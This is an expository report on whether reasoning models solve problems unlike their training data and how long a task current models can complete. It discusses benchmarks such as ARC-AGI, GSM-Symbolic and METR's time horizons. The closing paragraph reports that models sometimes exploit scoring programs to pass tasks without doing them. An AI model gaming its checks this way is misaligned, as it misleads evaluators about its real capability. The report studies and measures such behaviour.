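# Whether reasoning models can solve long problems unlike those they were trained on

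## What counts as an unseen problem and what counts as a long one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples. Such models do very well on competition mathematics and programming. There is more dispute about how well they do on problems unlike those in their training, especially problems that take many steps. Some of it comes from loose vocabulary. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, a study of route-finding on grid maps, calls generalisation in reasoning models "still vaguely defined and poorly understood". Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model solved a new problem or a long one, because they mean different things by "new" and "long".

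### How training produces a reasoning model

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, engineers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). This produces the base model. Many developers then add mid-training, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes as a bridge between pretraining and what follows, typically with higher-quality or instruction-style data. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers.

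Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this last stage in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model produces a text y for a problem x, and a verifier returns a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training raises the expected value of r over the training problems. In this basic form, nobody grades the steps leading to the answer.

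*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run in detail. A first version of the model, R1-Zero, started from a base model and made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning in the prescribed format. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. An attempt that succeeded where most others failed was therefore strongly reinforced, while no attempt was favored if all 16 earned the same reward. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew steadily longer, though the model was not rewarded for length.

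A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a longer response helps by giving it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results, which it can read back and build on. It can also reread and correct earlier lines, which R1-Zero did more often as training went on.

### Training and test distributions

The standard definition of "unlike the training data" is statistical. It compares distributions, which assign a probability to every possible pair of a problem X and an answer Y. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data in-distribution when the training distribution P(X, Y) and the test distribution Q(X, Y) are the same, and out-of-distribution when they differ. They can differ through covariate shift, where the mix of problems changes but each problem keeps its answer, or through what the survey calls semantic shift,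 where the relation between problems and answers changes too.

Nearly all of mathematics falls under covariate shift, in which the frequency of a problem changes between training and test but its correct answer does not. For example, 17 × 23 may appear more often in the test than in training, but the answer is still 391. An unfamiliar game in which the "up" key moves a piece sideways is an example of concept shift, because the right response to the same screen has changed.

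The definition matters because standard machine learning theory assumes that P and Q are equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when they differ, there is an extra source of error besides the usual one from having finitely many examples, and that good performance on P guarantees nothing about Q without a further assumption about how the two are related.

To apply any of this, one has to know P, and outsiders don't know it for most leading models because developers rarely publish their pretraining corpora. There is also more than one P, since models are trained in stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an input is out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is sufficiently improbable under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may then be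 in-distribution for pretraining but out-of-distribution for the later instruction data. If the model fails on it, the cause is probably the format, and more knowledge of programming wouldn't help. This seems clearly better than using a single P, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and outsiders can't compute the probability for a closed model. The problem is older than reasoning models. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classified 619 experiments on generalisation and included "assumed" among its categories of shift.

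Zhang and colleagues get around the secrecy of pretraining data by making their own. They trained small models, of 100 million parameters, from scratch on synthetic word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so problems with 11 to 20 operations are outside the pretraining distribution. Both the models and the problems are very simple, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to models thousands of times larger.

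Even when P is known, labeling a problem only as inside or outside the distribution loses information. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) argues that most comparisons report one score for each category, which hides how performance declines with distance. It instead pairs each training example with test variants at five controlled distances from that example.

### The geometric sense of "extrapolation"

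Geometry seems to offer a firmer definition of an unseen problem. Each training example can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions; for an image, each pixel value is one dimension. The convex hull of the points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. A new example inside the hull requires interpolation, and one outside it requires extrapolation. By this definition, a model that "only interpolates" fills in gaps between its training examples.

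*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that a new point is unlikely to fall inside the convex hull of the training examples when the number of dimensions, d, is large. The argument starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

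How often new points fall inside the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, even if the data occupy only a thin curved surface within it, as real data arguably do. Balestriero and colleagues found that this held even for a one-dimensional curve winding through many dimensions. They also tested whether interpolation happens in a network's internal representation rather than among raw pixels. They picked a few dimensions at random from an image classifier's 512-dimensional representation and counted how many test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell inside the hull of the training images. About 90% did with 10 dimensions, about 26% with 20, and about 1% with 30.

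So practically every new input, even an easy one, requires extrapolation in this geometric sense. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that this holds even when training and test data come from the same distribution. The experiments used images and synthetic points, not text, but the internal representations of large language models have thousands of dimensions, so the result probably applies to them too. Proving that a reasoning model extrapolates in this sense would therefore not be evidence that it can handle a new kind of problem.

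### Chollet's levels of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a tic-tac-toe program that works through every position and so never faces uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution after dense sampling of it, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs is given another. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also mentions universality, which extends beyond the range of tasks relevant to humans, mainly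 to set it aside as a goal.

The levels are qualitative and the borders between them are vague. His distinction about whose experience counts is more useful here. System-centric generalisation concerns situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation concerns situations new to both the system and its developer. If an engineer studies a type of puzzle and codes a method for it, the program may solve puzzles it has never seen, but the engineer did the generalising.

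With reasoning models, the developer usually contributes training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a loop in which a model generates puzzles in the style of a benchmark and solves them, a checker discards the wrong solutions, and the developer trains on the rest. The loop can reach millions of puzzles. Each test puzzle is still new to the model, but the training data contain so many similar puzzles that the benchmark now tests local rather than broad generalisation. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that this happened to its own first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. This matters a great deal if the score is supposed to predict performance on problems that nobody prepared for, though not much to a customer who has puzzles of that type to solve.

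### Six kinds of novelty

For reading experiments it helps to be more specific about what has changed between training and test.

1. **New numbers.** Training has four boxes of 12 pencils, the test has seven boxes of 15. This sounds trivial, but *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recalls that an earlier benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, swapped names and numbers in school word problems and found that the scores of the models it tested dropped significantly.
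2. **New wording.** A calculation about animals in a zoo becomes the same calculation about teachers in a school, one of the changes of setting that Zhang and colleagues use.
3. **More steps.** A model that has learned to count the rectangles inside a regular octagon must count them inside a dodecagon. The example comes from Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a benchmark of mathematical problems.
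4. **A new combination of known skills.** OMEGA's training problems include greatest common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, roots of polynomials. A test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factorise both and the shared factor, x² + 1, appears.
5. **A method not seen before.** In training the model counts the five-letter words that one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, and it can do so case by case. The test allows words of any length n, with each of three letters available n − 1 times. Listing cases now leads nowhere quickly. The short way is to count all 3ⁿ strings and take away the three that repeat a single letter throughout.
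6. **An environment with unknown rules.** In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, with no instructions and no stated goal. It has to find out by acting what the actions do and what counts as winning.

(Sun and colleagues call the third, fourth and fifth kinds exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation.)

From here on, a model *recombines* when its training data contain every skill a solution needs and only the arrangement is new. It *extrapolates* when the solution needs something missing from the training data, either a longer run of a procedure, a method, or the rules of the environment. Problems that change only the numbers or wording of a format common in its training data require neither recombination nor extrapolation. They test local generalisation, but failing them is good reason to doubt a model's successes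 elsewhere.

The line between recombination and extrapolation is not sharp. Solving a 15-operation problem after training on 10 could count as recombining single operations, and Zhang and colleagues describe it roughly that way. This report classes it as extrapolation because the length is outside the training range. Both terms also depend on which stage of training is meant. For example, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a textbook technique that almost certainly appears in the pretraining data of any model trained on the web. OMEGA treats it as new relative to the problems that Sun and colleagues used for further training. That is still worth testing, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model had never encountered the method.

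### Steps, tokens and human time

Length in *steps* is the number of operations that a solution requires. Steps matter most when they depend on one another, because an error in a chain spoils everything after it. A hundred unrelated sums, by contrast, are a hundred short problems. Published counts don't always separate dependent steps from independent ones. Zhang and colleagues represent each problem as a graph of quantities and measure its complexity by the total number of dependencies, so a problem with 12 operations may be one chain of 12 or several shorter chains that meet at the end.

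Length in *tokens* is the amount of text the model writes. It determines cost and is capped. R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per attempt for most of its training, and 65,536 after that. Token length is a poor measure of the problem itself. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training even though the questions did not, and Sun and colleagues found models that often reached a correct solution early and then wrote many more tokens checking it.

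*Human working time* is how long a person needs to complete a task. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people take an average of about 30 seconds per task in the first ARC-AGI benchmark and about 300 seconds in the second, although both use the same format of small coloured grids. Working time can be measured for almost any kind of work, and the evaluation organisation METR bases its time horizon on it. But it mixes length with difficulty. A mathematician may need a week to find a three-line proof, while multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes hundreds of easy steps. Working time also depends on whether the person is a specialist or a newcomer.

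### Success in one attempt and in many

Models sample their output at random, so a model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@10 is about 18%, and its pass@128 is about 92%.

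Since p is unknown, the formula needs an estimate, but using the observed success rate gives an answer that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead draws n attempts, where n is at least k, and computes the chance that k of them, picked without replacement, would all be failures.

The worked case applies to a single problem, not to an average across a benchmark. Suppose one model solves every problem on 2% of attempts, while another always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 2%, but at k = 128 the first reaches 92% and the second is still at 2%. Researchers therefore look at large k to find out what a model can solve at all, as opposed to what it solves reliably. Yue and colleagues use pass@k this way, not as a measure of practical usefulness. One correct answer among 128 is little help to someone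 who has no way to check them.

A model is also more likely to succeed by luck when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would get about 12% at k = 128. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of steps for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 from the AIME, with a seventh too ambiguous to judge. Luck is less of a concern for code, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

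## How to test whether a problem is new to a model

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data, makes it hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or was trained on the problem. One check is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test, but outsiders usually don't have the data, and the search misses paraphrases. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which such a search missed rephrased test problems that still affected scores.

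Researchers have therefore turned to less direct methods. They can keep the test private, rewrite it, trace an answer back to training documents, train a model on data they wrote themselves, or measure how similar two problems are. Each method misses something, usually because a problem can be only partly new.

### Hidden and recent tests

The simplest precaution is to keep the test secret, or to write it after the developer has finished collecting training data. The International Mathematical Olympiad in effect takes the second approach, since its problems are new every year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the gold medal that AI reasoning systems achieved there in 2025 among that year's main advances. The systems are very unlikely to have copied the solutions, because none had been published. But olympiad problems draw on a stock of techniques illustrated in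 decades of published solutions, so using new problems rules out memorised answers much more firmly than memorised methods.

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 (2019) to make memorised methods useless too. Each task has its own rule and shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the second grid follows from the first by that rule. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the rules require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often several applied in sequence. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it.

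The foundation keeps its official scoring tasks private. Testing a company's model requires sending tasks to the company's servers, so the foundation uses a "semi-private" set of 120 tasks for these tests and accepts some risk of a leak. It reserves another 120 tasks for the final scoring of its competitions.

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for years. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% with a brute-force search over hand-written operations, and language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly in March 2026. Reasoning models made quick progress, raising scores on ARC-AGI-2 from about 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in 2026. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and a harness from the company Poetiq raised that to 54% at $31 per task.

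The foundation thinks models have partly learned to work out unfamiliar rules, but it found a reason for doubt while testing Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as arrays of integers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each integer stood for. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour code.

This is good evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but much weaker evidence about how far that material raised the score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colour code from them without practising on puzzles in bulk. Chollet and colleagues believe the exposure helped, but they could not measure by how much.

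The worry is that a model has practised this type of puzzle. Nobody claims that the private tasks leaked. A developer can train a model on millions of generated puzzles, and such dense sampling can replace adaptation, meaning the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. Suppose, for illustration, that every puzzle applied three operations in order, drawn from a stock of 50 (such as reflecting the grid or recolouring objects by size). There would be 50³ = 125,000 possible rules, and a million random puzzles would cover each rule eight times on average and miss only about one in 3,000. A hidden puzzle from the same stock would show grids the model had never seen, but the model would only have to recognise a rule it had already practised. Real ARC rules are more varied, and nobody can compute the actual coverage without a full list of the operations.

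A system can solve some of the puzzles without practising on any others. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network of only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A large model with a high score may therefore have practised some of the rules in training and worked out others afresh, and we can't tell from the score how many of each.

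Keeping test problems secret is therefore no longer enough. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers have to make their hidden problems different in kind from anything they publish. The ARC Prize Foundation's third benchmark, a set of interactive games, is an attempt to do this.

### Rewriting known problems

If a model has memorised a problem, changing the details should lower its score. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built the *GSM-Symbolic* benchmark on this idea. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and replaced the names and numbers with variables, adding conditions to keep the answers whole numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that need the same reasoning steps as the originals.

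Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 did better on the original questions than on the typical set of variants. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Changing names lowered scores less than changing numbers did. The researchers offered contamination as one explanation, but also hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

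Their most quoted experiment, GSM-NoOp, added a clause to math word problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185, as did the much weaker Llama3-8B. Accuracy fell for every model, in one case by more than 65%.

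*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) criticized the paper's statistics within weeks, as part of a call for more careful analysis of language models in general. A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of four percentage points, so a drop of a few points may be noise. The 5,000 variants help less than their number suggests, because 50 versions of one question are not independent.

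Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline difficulty for each question, then refitted it on 2,000 resamplings of the 100 templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has seen the question before. To control for this, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which roughly counts their digits. Half of the significant changes were then no longer significant.

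A non-significant drop doesn't prove that there was no drop, especially with only 100 original questions. But the claim that models in general do worse when the numbers change looks much weaker than it did in 2024, though this analysis leaves out the closed models and the irrelevant clauses.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examines the supposedly irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the post uses 945 new clauses written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On all 945, the accuracy of GPT-4o and two current Claude models dropped by almost the same amount as in the original paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, the clause that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly does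 change the points total. On the 117, the drop was between zero and two percentage points, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Much of the apparent failure may therefore have come from models reasonably interpreting badly written questions. However, the clauses that one language model recognises as irrelevant are presumably the ones that other language models find easiest to ignore, so the 117 that passed the filter may be an easy sample. A second, more lenient auditor somewhat reduces this concern, because it kept 36% of the clauses and the drops in accuracy still disappeared. Bad wording also doesn't explain the errors on the kiwi problem, since small kiwis should still be counted. Most likely, the 2024 models had a real weakness that the benchmark exaggerated, and current models mostly no longer have it on school arithmetic.

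Rewriting a problem is more informative when the model's score falls than when it holds steady. If the new version is no harder, a fall shows that the original score depended on the particular wording or numbers. A steady score shows only local generalisation, because the steps haven't changed. Developers can also train on templates as easily as on fixed questions once the templates are public.

### Tracing answers to training documents

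Someone with access to the training data can investigate which documents led a model to a given answer. The exact method is to delete a document, retrain the model and compare the new model with the original, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a document without retraining.

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the total loss, a measure of prediction error. Suppose one document x had counted very slightly more. The best parameters would then shift in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ). Here ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the loss on x, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the error on x fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the total loss curves in every direction. To find what this shift does to a given answer, one multiplies it by the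 gradient of f, a function that measures how well the model predicts that answer:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

A document is highly influential if training on it shifts the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the calculation uses a heavily simplified version.

Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions, which covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers.

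If the models were looking up answers to the mathematical questions, documents containing those answers should rank among the most influential. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Missing answers don't explain this result, because Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample of 5 million documents.

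Documents that show how to do the calculation did rank highly. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that was influential for one slope question tended to be influential for the others, even when the numbers differed. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so superficial resemblance probably doesn't explain it.

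The numbers in these problems were new to the models, but the method was already in their training data. The result is evidence against the view that models merely retrieve answers, at least for easy problems that they solve reliably (Ruis and colleagues picked types on which the models scored at least 80%). It is not evidence that a model can find a method missing from its training data.

The main weakness is the size of the sample. Its five million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, which would be 0.25% of a trillion-token corpus, so a document with the exact answer could be in the rest. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple sums, and they seem right, but it is harder to rule out for rarer problems. Searching everything is impractical because ranking an entire corpus for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. They also left out the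 data from later training. This omission matters more for a reasoning model than it did for theirs, because reinforcement learning shapes how the model reasons and trains it on text it produced itself.

### Training models on fully known data

Researchers who write all of a model's training data know exactly which problems are new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this with strings of letters in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem asks for two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also wrote all the training data for their controlled pretraining study, but used word problems.

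Zhao and colleagues' models got 100% of the problems completely right when the combinations of operations had occurred in training. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, and the score fell to 0.01%. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but then almost always gave a wrong answer, apparently because they continued as they would for the most similar combination from training.

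Another result shows why it is worth checking the steps as well as the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on only one order of the two operations, then tested them on the reverse order. The models kept using the order they had learned, so every intermediate string was wrong. Their answers were still all correct, because these two operations give the same result in either order: shifting the letters of APPLE first gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while rotating first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. When the researchers added a third operation for which order does matter, and reversed the order again, the models got no answers right.

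They conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which bounds the expected loss on the test:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of problems. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

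The theorem sets an upper limit on the test loss but does not imply that the loss must rise with Δ. If the tested combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Even perfect performance on the new combination would satisfy this bound, so the case for brittleness depends on the experiments.

Tiny models may not represent large ones, so Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They found similar failures at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models, training them further on the letter problems. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations. On a new combination of familiar operations, Llama3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Size alone, at least up to 14 billion parameters, doesn't seem to fix the problem.

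The objection that the training was too narrow is harder to answer. With only three combinations in the data, a model can score perfectly by learning a separate routine for each, and nothing pushes it towards the general idea of doing one operation and then another. By contrast, pretraining on much of the web exposes a model to many procedures combined in many ways. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a few letter puzzles doesn't remove this objection, because the test then measures what the fine-tuning taught, not what the model could do if someone explained the two operations in plain English and let it think at length.

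A further experiment supports the same conclusion. When Zhao and colleagues mixed in about 0.015% of examples of the unseen operations, the models quickly learned to handle them. They take this as support for their view that performance depends on what the training data cover. The result fits that view, but it also suggests that the models were already close to having the missing ability. If so little data is enough, a large and varied corpus may already contain enough examples for many tasks that look new. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that either the failures or the successes of small models apply to large ones.

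### Measuring novelty by compression

The last method compares problems with each other by the length of the programs that solve them. If two problems have much in common, one program that solves both should be much shorter than two separate programs combined. The ARC Prize Foundation used this as a practical check while building its third benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined.

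This check is attractive because it ignores appearances. Two games would pass if their underlying rules differed, even if they looked alike, and fail if only their colours and shapes differed. The check also gives a number, whereas the other methods often rely on someone's judgement of what counts as a close copy.

However, the threshold is very lenient. Let a and b be the lengths of the shortest programs for each game alone, and J the length of the shortest program for both. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so J is at least as large as either a or b, and therefore at least their average, (a + b)/2. The check flags a pair only if J is no larger than that average. With shortest programs, this can happen only when a, b and J are all equal, which means the second game needs no extra code.

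Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, and no general procedure can find the shortest one, so the check might flag two games as similar only because the joint program is written more concisely than the separate ones. The check also misses a lot of similarity. If each game needs 300 lines of code and they can share 250 of them, the joint program has 350 lines. That is 42% shorter than the 600 lines of the two separate programs, yet the games pass as distinct. The check is useful for catching near-duplicates, but passing it is weak evidence of novelty.

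It also compares the games with one another and doesn't directly measure how they relate to the model's training data. The ideal measure would be the length of the shortest description of a solution *given* everything in that data. A rough substitute is the number of bits needed to encode the solution using the model's own probabilities. A solution with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. But a high bit count may only mean that the solution is long or oddly worded, since every token the model cannot predict with certainty adds to the total.

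## How long a task current models can complete

A task's length is easier to measure than its novelty. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

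### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started from 170 tasks. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script. One 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

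Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated the lengths of those tasks.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times, inside a harness that let it use tools, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

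P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, which is h × 4^(−1/β) if the logarithms are natural.

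OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. If o3's 80% horizon was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts 12% success on an 18-hour task. Extrapolating the curve also gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but the data are not enough to support that estimate. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

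The curve describes averages, and results on single tasks can be far from it. METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so many of the outcomes depend on something other than length.

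### From minutes to hours

Most of the following values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
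| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7 per year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17, so a forecast depends heavily on the start date used.

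Those January figures predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters away from extreme values. The fix lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. This is small compared with the growth over three years and with the other uncertainties.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human completion times as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single value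 in the table, though it could also be biased if stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much smaller than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

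This makes the recent progress look more impressive. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1, which took 21 months, falls within the easy stretch. The eighteenfold increase from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 took 14 months and lies entirely beyond that stretch.

However, the last value in the table is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. Placing the 50% point on the curve requires plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

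The psychologist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar. He points out that a model can exhaust the task suite at a 50% success rate and still have plenty of room for improvement at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours, which is well inside the range that the tasks cover. The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding what to give a model without checking its work, though it still allows one failure in five.

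A model may also cheat by exploiting the scoring program to get a passing score without doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically, and people then review them and rescore them where necessary. Counting a cheating run as a success inflates the horizon, while counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating. The choice can change the estimate a lot for a model that cheats often, so METR gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

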